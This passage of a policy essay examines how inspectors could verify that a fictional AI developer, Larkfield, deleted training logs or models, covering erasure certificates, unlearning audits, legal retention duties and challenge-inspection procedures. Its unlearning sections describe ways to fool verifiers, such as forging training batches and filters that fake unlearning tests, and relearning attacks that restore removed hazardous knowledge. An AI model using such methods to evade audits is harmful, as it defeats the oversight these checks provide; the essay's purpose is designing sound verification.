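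Storage size is also a practical limit. Sending 80 GB over a link of 10 gigabits a second takes 64 seconds. If Larkfield has 10 petabytes of storage, filling it at 100 gigabits a second would take more than nine days, and Larkfield would first have to move everything it wanted to keep. The most realistic use is on a few machines that must be empty, such as the sealed machine before a test. Amodo lists proofs of secure erasure among the supporting technologies that verification between the United States and China might need.

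### When the inspectors are the ones erasing

Those machines include the inspectors' own computer. At the end of an inspection, Larkfield becomes the verifier, and proofs of secure erasure suit this case fairly well. The computer is small and has been in Larkfield's building throughout, and Larkfield can fill its memory with random data without learning which files the inspectors had been studying.

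The inspectors can make deletion easier to certify by collecting less data. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the sensitive data stored for verification, such as keeping it for only a few days, keeping it encrypted in the owner's jurisdiction, or storing only a small sample. In one version of sampling, the inspectors pick records from a list of hashes without seeing the data, and Larkfield stores only those records for later checks.

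If the two sides are rival states, software proof of deletion may not satisfy the host, which could suspect that a computer the inspectors brought has hidden memory. The host might prefer to confiscate the drives, but these may also hold test questions that the inspectors want to protect. The two sides could resolve this by jointly melting the drives on site.

Erasing everything on the last day would leave the inspectors unable to defend their report. If Larkfield later denied that four test runs were missing from its log, they would have only their notes and the hashes they took home. The hashes can show whether a file Larkfield produces is the one they read, but not what was in a file it withholds. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the evidence and leave it with the neutral referee, with Larkfield and the inspectors each holding half of the key. When the dispute period ends, each side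 destroys its half and the referee erases the file. The referee should have a way to recover the key until then, or Larkfield could make the evidence unreadable by destroying its half early.

### Three deletions that went wrong

While photographing roads for Street View, Google's cars recorded fragments of emails, passwords and other traffic from unprotected wireless networks. In May 2010, Google destroyed the data it had identified as coming from Ireland. An outside security firm, iSEC Partners, witnessed the destruction and confirmed it in a letter. Google later assured Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, that it had deleted the British data too. In July 2012, Google admitted that a manual review of thousands of disks had found more of the data, from Britain, Ireland and several other countries. In 2013, the British regulator ordered Google to delete what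 was left.

As far as anyone knows, the first erasure worked on every disk that Google listed, but the list was incomplete. The outside witness could report honestly on the disks in the room without knowing that others existed, so the inspectors at Larkfield should probably spend more time checking the list than watching drives being destroyed.

In 2015, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted it. Facebook suspended the firm in March 2018, citing reports that some of the data still existed. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything. Facebook had accepted signed certificates without sending a witness or inspecting any machines, so it had no evidence of its own to settle the dispute.

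Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which fined the bank $35 million in 2022, the company sold many of the devices, and some appeared on an online auction site with customers' data still on them. Larkfield's inspectors should therefore trace each drive to the furnace by its serial number, and not treat a supplier's invoice as proof that the drive got there.

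### Why a copy can always be somewhere else

Better lists and witnesses would have prevented much of this, but no procedure can rule out a surviving copy of Larkfield's logs. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because plutonium moved to a secret site is missing from the declared one. Copying a file, by contrast, leaves the original unchanged, and erasing the original does not affect the copy.

An engineer at Larkfield could keep a copy of the logs on a memory stick at home and tell nobody. Every drive, backup and purchase record in the building could be identical to what it would be if every copy were gone, so no test of those things could distinguish the two cases. To rule out a hidden copy, the inspectors would have to search the engineer's home and everywhere else a memory stick could be.

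Inspectors can still lower their estimate of the chance that a copy survives. Suppose that before the search they put this chance at 20%, and think a surviving copy has a 50% chance of being somewhere missing from Larkfield's list. If they search every listed place perfectly and find nothing, the chance that a copy survives falls to (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 11%. Searching the same places again cannot lower it further, so they would need information about unlisted places, for example from employees or suppliers.

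Controlling copying from the day the data are created helps far more. Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-hashing taps are meant to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of undeclared work out of a data centre by cable. Their design also removes messages hidden in the timing of the traffic. If such a system had been running since before Larkfield's training run, the inspectors could check whether the logs had ever left by cable, though somebody could still have carried them out on a drive.

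Scher and Thiergart apply similar reasoning to a model's weights. They consider the most promising way to oversee all use of a model to be keeping its weights in a few monitored locations, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking them. This would make a later deletion much easier to certify, because the inspectors would have a short list of places to check and a record of who had entered them. That record would have to be kept from the start.

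### A certificate that claims only what the inspectors know

The storage industry has not settled what counts as proof of deletion. SNIA's presentation, whose speakers included the two people who wrote the NIST guidelines, lists "What constitutes 'proof' of sanitization?" among its open questions. According to the draft guidelines, if an organisation loses track of its devices, its records "will only show that specific media was sanitized".

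Under the guidelines, each device should have a certificate with the manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and technique of erasure, the tool and its version, the method of verification, and the name and signature of the person responsible. Information about backups is optional in the guidelines but should be compulsory for Larkfield, and the device records should be attached to a broader certificate about the logs.

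The left column below shows what Larkfield might like the inspectors to sign, and the right column shows what they could honestly sign after a good inspection. All the details are invented.

| | Claims too much | Claims what the inspectors established |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All data from the training run | The 212 log files whose names and hashes are in the attached list. The certificate does not cover the training data, or anything that a model may have retained from it. |
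| Places | All of Larkfield's systems | The 14 places where Larkfield declared copies, out of 400 on its storage list |
| Erasure | Permanent and complete | Larkfield melted nine drives and purged two in front of the inspectors. A cloud supplier states that it destroyed the keys to three encrypted backups, which the inspectors did not see. |
| Tests | Independently verified | The inspectors searched 300 of the other 386 places, chosen at random, for the files' hashes and the name of the training run. They found no copy. |
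| Chance of error | None given | If one exact copy survived in those 386 places, the search had a 22% chance of missing it. The chance is higher for a compressed or encrypted copy. |
| History | Not mentioned | Larkfield says that it first deleted the logs before the inspection. The inspectors could not establish whether anyone had copied them by then. |
| Not checked | Nothing | Employees' personal devices, the supplier's own systems, and any place missing from Larkfield's list |
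| Conclusion | No copy of the logs exists. | The inspectors witnessed the erasure of 11 declared copies and found no others where they searched. |

Larkfield's lawyers may object that the second certificate makes a successful deletion look doubtful. The company could improve the certificate by giving the inspectors access to the supplier or by letting them search the remaining 86 places. Searching those places would take another 43 hours, at half an hour each, and would reduce the 22% to zero for an exact copy in a listed place. The conclusion would still apply only to the places the inspectors had searched.

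## When deletion is not enough, or should not happen

Melting the drives that held Larkfield's logs does not change the model Larkfield trained on the disputed data, and that model may have retained some of the logs. An outsider can sometimes tell whether particular records were in a finished model's training data. This is called *membership inference*, and it works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on.

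Larkfield can destroy the model, retrain it without the disputed data, or *unlearn* the data, which means adjusting the existing weights to remove the data's influence. Inspectors can check destruction and retraining much better than unlearning.

### Destroying the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy models. According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, the FTC told Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to destroy algorithms derived from data that the firm had collected without proper consent. In the FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, the *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy every model it had developed "in whole or in part" from the faces and other biometric data of the app's users. A settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, quoted by Mintz (2024), used similar wording.

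Everalbum had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand records and interview willing staff, but the order didn't require an outside witness. The threat of perjury makes an executive more careful, but an executive can't report a copy they don't know about.

A recent case had even weaker checks. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave 3 million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. After OkCupid settled with the FTC in March 2026, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos, and told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai did not respond when asked how many models there were or how long it had used them. An inspector would start with those questions. The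 FTC may also order fewer deletions in future. Commissioner Mark Meador told Law360 that people view such orders as "the more extreme measures".

At Larkfield, the inspectors would first need to know which other models are related to the one due for deletion. A copy that Larkfield has trained a little further has a different hash, but its weights are usually still close to the original's. The inspectors should therefore compare the original with every other model Larkfield holds before anyone destroys it. They can't use this comparison to find a smaller model trained on the original's answers, because the two sets of weights may have nothing in common, so they also need the training records.

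An order also has to specify which later models derived from the disputed one it covers. If the disputed model generated 5% of the training text for Larkfield's next model, a literal reading of "in whole or in part" might require Larkfield to destroy both.

### Retraining without the data

Retraining from scratch is the cleanest remedy that leaves Larkfield with a model. If the disputed run took 18 million chip-hours, as many as the company's largest run, repeating it would cost $36 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

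Planning ahead can reduce the retraining that a deletion requires. A developer can split its data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. A deletion request then usually affects only one of the 20 models. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that this makes the combined model less useful. Larkfield could instead go back to a checkpoint from before the disputed data entered the training. If the data entered nine-tenths of the way through, Larkfield would have to repeat only the last tenth. The inspectors would want a hash of that checkpoint recorded when it was saved.

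Inspectors can check a retraining by recomputing stretches of it, from one saved checkpoint to the next. They need a record of the checkpoints and the batches of examples used between them. Suppose Larkfield saved 1,000 checkpoints, and each stretch between them took 18,000 chip-hours. If it secretly used the disputed data in 10% of the stretches, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one of those, as with altered transcripts. Recomputing 29 stretches takes 522,000 chip-hours, or about 26 hours on all of Larkfield's 20,000 chips.

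A false record might pass this check. At each step, training averages the weight changes computed from the examples in a batch. If two examples would move a weight by 3 and by 1, the average is 2, and two other examples that would each move it by 2 have the same effect. Larkfield could therefore train on a batch containing a forbidden example and later list a harmless batch with the same average instead. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls this *forging*.

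The researchers tested forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each training step that had used the example to be deleted, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose result came closest to the real checkpoint. With batches of 1,000 examples, the distance between the forged result and the real checkpoint was about one-millionth. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, forging becomes ever easier as batches grow.

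Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove from a model's final weights that it has unlearned data, because the same weights could have come from training with or without that data. A record of checkpoints isn't proof either, since the company could have forged the batches. An auditor has to check the process that produced the model.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested how easily data forging can be detected. They measured how much honest repetitions of the same training step differ because of rounding. Existing forging methods produced larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude, so a verifier who accepts only differences as small as those from honest rounding would catch them. Inspectors on the premises can use the original hardware and software, so they might even demand an exact match.

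This reply makes training records much more credible, but it doesn't help someone who has only the final weights, and so has no training steps to repeat. The inspectors at Larkfield could make forging harder still by choosing the random starting weights and the order of the data before the retraining begins. Larkfield then couldn't reuse its old checkpoints or pick convenient batches afterwards. The inspectors would still have to check that the approved data don't include the disputed data under another name.

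Cryptography could in principle replace some of this work. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a model has unlearned data without revealing the data, and includes defences against two known kinds of forgery. Such proofs are slow even for a single answer from a modest-sized model, so they are unlikely to cover a training run of Larkfield's size soon.

### Adjusting the weights instead

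Developers want unlearning to work because it takes far less computation than retraining. But a dishonest developer can fake the answers when an inspector tests for it by asking the model about the deleted data. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built a filter that recognises the deleted records and returns answers typical of records the model has never seen, while leaving the model itself unchanged. Such fakes fooled tests based on a model's answers about 97% of the time.

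Their alternative compares the internal activity of the original model and the supposedly unlearned one, both on the deleted records and on similar records that the developer was allowed to keep. Real unlearning should change this activity more for the deleted records than for the kept ones. The method rejected over 99% of the fakes, and its overall accuracy was 99% for requests to forget a whole category and 95% for requests to forget individual records. Zhou and colleagues tested it only on image models and assumed that the verifier sees the true activity of the submitted model. An on-site inspector can help ensure this by checking the model's hash and the software that runs it.

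Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, whose strength is measured by a number, ε. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely with the unlearned model as with one retrained without the data, or vice versa. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the two models are nearly impossible to tell apart. At ε = 50 it is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing.

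Sarmasarkar and colleagues devised an audit of unlearning claims. They train a model on a random selection of candidate batches, unlearn those batches, and then try to guess from the resulting model which candidates were in the training data. If the guesses are reliably better than chance, they give a minimum value for ε. This minimum was very small for methods with formal guarantees, but often exceeded 50 to 60 for methods without them. The audit can refute a claim of unlearning but never confirm one, because a better guessing method might yield a higher minimum. It also needs many rounds of training, which rules it out for a frontier model.

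### Whether the knowledge comes back

A harsher test is to train the model a little more and see whether the lost knowledge returns. The review *SoK* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it, and that further training on related but harmless text can restore it. Results from 2026 mostly agree:

- *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested well-known methods on knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. After trying enough settings for the size of the training steps, an attacker could restore the knowledge with every method.
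- *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that neither its own method nor earlier ones withstood such training.
- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation. Most methods change the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily restores. Targeting the weaker patterns worked better.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) is an exception. It removed five topics from a model and then retrained the model on two of them. After 1,000 steps, the model could answer only 9 of 60 questions about the other three.

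Quick recovery doesn't prove that unlearning failed, though. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model that never saw a dataset can recover the removed ability in a single training step. *DETER* (2026) measured how much medical text a model needed to catch up with one trained on everything. Models whose developers had actively suppressed the subject during training needed much more than models whose developers had only filtered it out. Resistance to relearning therefore measures how hard it is to restore an ability, not whether the deleted data still influence the weights.

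The inspectors need a comparison model to separate the two. Suppose the disputed data contained 1,000 private facts. The inspectors train a copy of Larkfield's model on 500 of them and test it on the other 500. If the copy gets 200 right, and a similar model originally trained without the data gets 10 right after the same additional training, most of those 200 facts had survived the unlearning. If both models get 10 right, the inspectors can report that this test found no trace.

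Unlearning may still be worthwhile if Larkfield keeps the weights private. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* points out that a developer can, with little compute, reapply unlearning after each round of training. That would not help once somebody has stolen or published the weights.

| Remedy | What inspectors can confirm | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the model | Larkfield erased the listed checkpoints | Unlisted copies, and models trained on its answers |
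| Retrain | Random stretches of the training reproduce with the approved data | Disputed data hidden among the approved data |
| Unlearn | Larkfield ran the stated method, and certain tests found no trace | Traces that a better test would find |

Several of these checks require what Larkfield is supposed to delete. Zhou and colleagues' method requires the original model and the deleted records, and the relearning test requires the private facts. Larkfield should therefore give the inspectors sealed copies, and erase them once the checks are finished.

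### The court order to keep ChatGPT logs

Courts have faced the same problem on a much larger scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, partly because users had asked it to.

In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. Four months later, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it, and the order still applied that summer.

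OpenAI objected, but Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* explains that the court thought it too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving logs would be misleading.

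The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, lifted that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

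In July 2025, while that duty was still in force, the publishers also asked the court to make OpenAI produce logs, and the company resisted. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymised logs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). A sample that size is good for estimating rates. If one chat in a million reproduces an article, the sample should contain about 20 such chats. But if there are 20 billion logs in total, any particular chat has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample.

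In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, an accusation the company called "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August OpenAI told the court that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). In a separate dispute, a hearing addressed whether OpenAI must disclose its lawyers' messages about its deletion of pirated data (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge*, 2026). Larkfield could likewise be suspected of a cover-up if it erases data it had no right to hold.

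### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

A party to an American lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can foresee the case. If records are lost because the party intended to deprive the other side of them, Rule 37(e) of the federal civil procedure rules allows a judge to tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to that party, or even to decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

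AI laws also impose record-keeping and reporting duties. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. They must also report a serious incident within at most 15 days, and until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by a year or more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

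Neither law sets a general retention period for training logs like Larkfield's. Developers often discover incidents late, so a duty to report them is of limited use without records. Anthropic, for example, could review its past cybersecurity evaluations only because it still had records of them.

### Fixed periods, sealed copies and hashes

A fixed retention period is the simplest compromise. If Larkfield deletes every training log after 24 months, nobody needs to wonder why it deleted a particular one. But if it keeps logs for only six months, a log will be gone by the time a complaint about it arrives in the eighth. Scheduled deletion must also stop when an investigation becomes likely. Before Arthur Andersen's staff shredded the Enron documents, a lawyer at the firm had reminded colleagues of its policy on retaining and destroying documents.

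Larkfield could keep a small random sample for longer. It should choose the sample when it creates the logs, before anyone knows which ones will be embarrassing. This would avoid the bias that worried Stein, though a small sample would probably miss any single incident.

A sealed copy preserves all the data but prevents Larkfield from using it. The neutral referee who holds the inspectors' evidence could also hold this copy, in encrypted form. Larkfield, the inspectors and the referee would each hold one of three shares of the key. Any two shares would open the file, so no single party could block access by losing its share. However, thieves could target the copy, a court could order the parties to open it, and people who asked for deletion would not have had their requests fully met. The copy therefore needs an expiry date, and the deletion certificate must mention that the copy exists.

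Keeping only hashes protects privacy much better but preserves much less. Suppose Larkfield has erased its 212 log files and the inspectors still have the hashes.

| What happens later | What the hashes can prove | What they cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| A former engineer produces a file that matches one of them | The file is identical to a listed log, so a copy survived | Who copied it, or when |
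| The engineer's file matches none of them | It is not an exact copy of a listed log | That it is fake, since changing one character changes the hash |
| Larkfield says the logs showed no misuse of the data | Nothing | What the logs contained |
| Larkfield produces a matching log to defend itself | The log has not changed since the inspectors recorded its hash | That the log was accurate in the first place |

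In the last case, Larkfield can prove what the log contained only by revealing that it had not deleted every copy. Anyone who expects to need the contents should keep a sealed copy.

Hashing a log in smaller pieces can help when only part of it needs to be kept. With one hash for a file of 2 million lines, Larkfield would need the entire file to prove that a single line is genuine. It can instead hash each line, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. To verify a line against that final hash, it needs only the line and 21 other hashes, because 2²¹ is just over 2 million. Larkfield could then keep the line that records an incident and delete the other lines.

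Hashes of short entries can also reveal the entries themselves. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. Larkfield should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it and leave those numbers with the referee. Once the referee destroys them, nobody can recover an entry by guessing, but its hash can no longer be used as evidence.

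For Larkfield's logs, the best combination is probably a sealed copy until any investigation or dispute ends, and only the hashes after that.

### Who should decide

Larkfield shouldn't decide whether to delete data for privacy or keep it as evidence, because it could choose whichever argument suits it. Inspectors shouldn't decide either, since they have no authority to waive other people's rights. If inspectors learn of a conflict, they should pause the erasure and refer the decision to someone who has that authority.

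Within one country, a court should decide whether to keep the data, after hearing from the privacy regulator as well as the parties. It should freeze the data first, since it can lift a freeze later but can't reverse an erasure, and then decide quickly. It should preserve only what the case requires. The ChatGPT order was defensible as an emergency measure, but it overrode every user's choice for more than four months, which was a long time.

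A court in one country may order a developer to keep data that another country's law requires it to delete. The EU's right to erasure has exceptions for legal claims and for duties under European law, but an American court order does not automatically count as such a duty. This may be why the October agreement let OpenAI stop keeping European users' logs.

Rival states have no common court, so their treaty should name a neutral panel and specify what happens until it rules. The default should be to keep a sealed copy that neither state can open alone. Weights that are dangerous to keep are a reasonable exception. If a state has trained a forbidden model, the harm from theft of the weights could outweigh their value to investigators. The panel could have inspectors test the model, record the hashes, seal the training logs, and then watch the state destroy the weights.

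The FTC's order to Everalbum includes a useful rule for any of these cases. The company could retain material that the law required it to keep, but had to describe it and name the legal duty. Within 30 days after that duty ended, it had to swear that it had deleted the material. If a court froze nine of Larkfield's log files, the certificate could include this entry:

- **Not erased:** Nine of the 212 log files, identified by hash in the attached list.
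- **Reason:** A court order to preserve them as evidence.
- **Location:** One encrypted copy, held by the referee. Larkfield has erased its own declared copies.
- **Access:** Only with the court's permission and two of the three key shares.
- **Next step:** Within 30 days after the order ends, the referee will erase the copy in front of the inspectors, who will then amend this certificate.

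## What happens when inspectors find a problem or are refused entry

Suppose the inspectors at Larkfield find a storage log entry showing that in March somebody copied 40 gigabytes from a drive that held the disputed logs to a server missing from Larkfield's storage list. The server may hold a surviving copy of those logs, or something harmless that a technician forgot to record. The IAEA (1993) told the UN Security Council that the reports that states file contain many errors, and that closer investigation normally clears them up.

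### From a discrepancy to a finding

The inspectors and Larkfield should agree on a procedure before anything goes wrong. The time limits below are suggestions, in calendar days.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | The lead inspector | One hour |
| Ask for an explanation | The lead inspector | 36 hours for Larkfield to acknowledge the question, and 5 days to answer it |
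| Widen the sample | The inspection team | 10 days |
| Call a second team | The neutral referee, who picks its members | 15 days |
| Report the facts | The inspectors, after considering Larkfield's requests for redactions | 14 days |
| Decide whether there was a breach, and what follows | A regulator, court or treaty body, if one has the power | 30 days |

The inspectors would publish within about 44 days, and a decision would come a month later. If they find an immediate danger, such as a model breaking into outside systems, they should call the authorities the same day.

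The inspectors preserve the evidence before they question Larkfield, because their questions would reveal what they have noticed. They record the hash of the log entry, have Larkfield suspend automatic deletion on the server, and seal a copy of the server's contents.

The limits for an explanation come from MIRI's draft treaty, published with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer, which must explain how the information resolves the doubt. A list of the copied files, with hashes that match what is on the server, would meet that requirement, but "It was a routine transfer" would not.

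How far inspectors should widen the sample depends on what they found. If they recompute 29 of the 200 transcripts from Larkfield's test and find one altered, the true share of altered transcripts could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 18%, or from 1 to 35 transcripts. Recomputing all 200 would cost about $50 at the price assumed earlier, so the inspectors should do it. For the copied files, they should search the unlisted server, everything else the same employee copied that month, and the 86 storage locations they had skipped.

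Inspectors should report facts and leave the verdict to someone else. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how technical staff establish what happened and the Executive Council, a committee of member states, judges whether it broke the rules. This division protects inspectors from political pressure, but the deciding body may never reach a verdict. For its first 15 years the Council decided mainly by consensus, and it delayed or avoided decisions when members disagreed. Larkfield's mandate can reduce the room for delay by defining a breach in advance, for example as any file outside the referee's sealed copy that matches one of the 212 hashes.

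### Why most first alarms are false

Suppose that 2% of inspection periods contain a real breach, and that inspectors catch 90% of breaches but raise a false alarm in 5% of clean periods. Out of 1,000 periods, 20 contain a breach and 980 are clean. The inspectors raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about 27% of their alarms (18 of 67) are real.

A second team with the same accuracy, working independently, changes this a great deal:

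| | Periods with a breach | Clean periods | Share with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| First team raises an alarm | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Both teams raise an alarm | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |

Requiring both teams to agree on a finding means that they catch fewer breaches, 81% instead of 90%. If the first team reports a breach and the second finds nothing, the chance that there is one falls to about 4%. That is still twice what it was before the inspection, so the inspectors might look at the same systems again on their next visit.

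The 87% figure also assumes that the two teams' mistakes are independent. If half of the first team's false alarms come from a fault in a log-reading program that both teams use, the second team will repeat those, and only 39% of the confirmed alarms will be real. The second team should therefore use its own software, and the referee should tell it where to look but not what the first team concluded.

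Larkfield has good reason to insist on this step, because an automatic fine for each alarm would regularly punish honest companies. If each inspection has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a company that is inspected monthly and never breaks a rule has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

Evidence from before an inspection matters as much as a second inspection team. If an engineer's tip has raised the chance of a breach to 20%, an alarm from one team raises it to 82%. This is a reason to send inspectors where there are already grounds for suspicion.

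### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed-access rules apply during a *challenge inspection*. Under Article IX, a member state that suspects another of a breach can demand an inspection anywhere on that state's territory. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Afterwards, the Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If it finds abuse, the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

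These powers are strong on paper, but no state had used them by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention.

Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection. In 2014, the year after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, new reports of chemical attacks emerged there, along with doubts about whether it had declared all its weapons. Trapp suggests that governments didn't request a challenge inspection because they feared the political risks and the damage a botched first inspection would do to the procedure itself. Instead, the OPCW sent fact-finding teams with Syria's consent. Their terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would accept, which exposed the teams to accusations of bias. *Requesting a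 Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

The consequences of not looking became clearer after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. Inspectors and the new authorities have since found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons, The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports. More than 100 sites may have been involved in addition to the 26 Syria had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. A challenge inspection might still have found nothing, because the accuser has to name the right site.

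States use the milder step of asking for clarification. In February 2026, five European governments accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexey Navalny in prison. On 5 March they formally asked Russia for clarification, and it replied on 13 March, within the ten-day limit. France wrote again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). That was 60 days after the request, when a state with unresolved doubts can call for a special session of all the members. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, doubted that an inspection would achieve much. In Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, he said that an ordinary laboratory had probably made the poison and could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived.

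### Article X of MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI based its challenge inspections on the chemical weapons procedure but made them faster. Under Article X, any party may request one if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. Once the Executive Council approves the request, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

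Watching the exits would work well against the removal of hidden hardware, because nobody could drive 10,000 chips out unnoticed, but it would do little to stop data from leaving. A 100-gigabit-per-second cable can carry a two-terabyte model checkpoint off the site in 160 seconds, so the inspectors would also need to tap or cut the site's network connections.

The limit of 20 protects states from harassment, but it makes good tips essential. If a country has 500 buildings that could hide a cluster, 20 random inspections have a 4% chance of including the right one. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger challenges automatically. It argues that states don't invoke the procedure against a violator with a powerful patron, so verification can't depend on a state's willingness to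 accuse another. That is a fair account of what happened with Syria. But with 500 monitored sites and a monthly false-alarm rate of 5%, automatic triggers would produce about 300 false alarms a year. A trigger should therefore lead first to a request for an explanation, and to an inspection only if the answer is inadequate.

A bigger weakness is that either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues' 2025 version starts with those two countries as the only members of the Executive Council and requires consensus. MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the unanimity requirement. An earlier version, on the website of a book about superintelligence, let a majority of the council approve an inspection (If Anyone Builds It, *Article X*) and had all the parties elect the council (*Article III*). Returning to a majority vote wouldn't help while the council has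 two members, because both would still have to agree.

Scher and colleagues would partly make up for this by having each country run its own verification effort, with full access to the treaty body's information. But intelligence agencies still couldn't take samples inside a building that refuses entry. The chemical weapons rule would be better, because it lets an inspection go ahead unless enough uninvolved members object. On a two-member council, both members would be involved, so neither could block an inspection.

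### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA can request a *special inspection* on its own initiative, without waiting for one state to accuse another. It first did so for an undeclared site in North Korea. North Korea's refusal established a breach but did not answer the question that had prompted the request.

In May 1992 North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. By July, the IAEA's samples did not fit this account. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the plutonium and the nuclear waste to "two gloves which don't match". The analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several campaigns, and therefore had produced more than it declared.

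The agency asked for explanations and operating records, took more samples and asked to see two suspected waste sites. In September its officials visited one, a building that their hosts said had one storey. Satellite photographs taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, somebody had covered the ground with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

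After months of informal requests, Blix formally demanded access on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency held that a military label does not exempt a site when there is evidence that it is relevant, but offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request and about nine months after the first discrepancies, the agency's Board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

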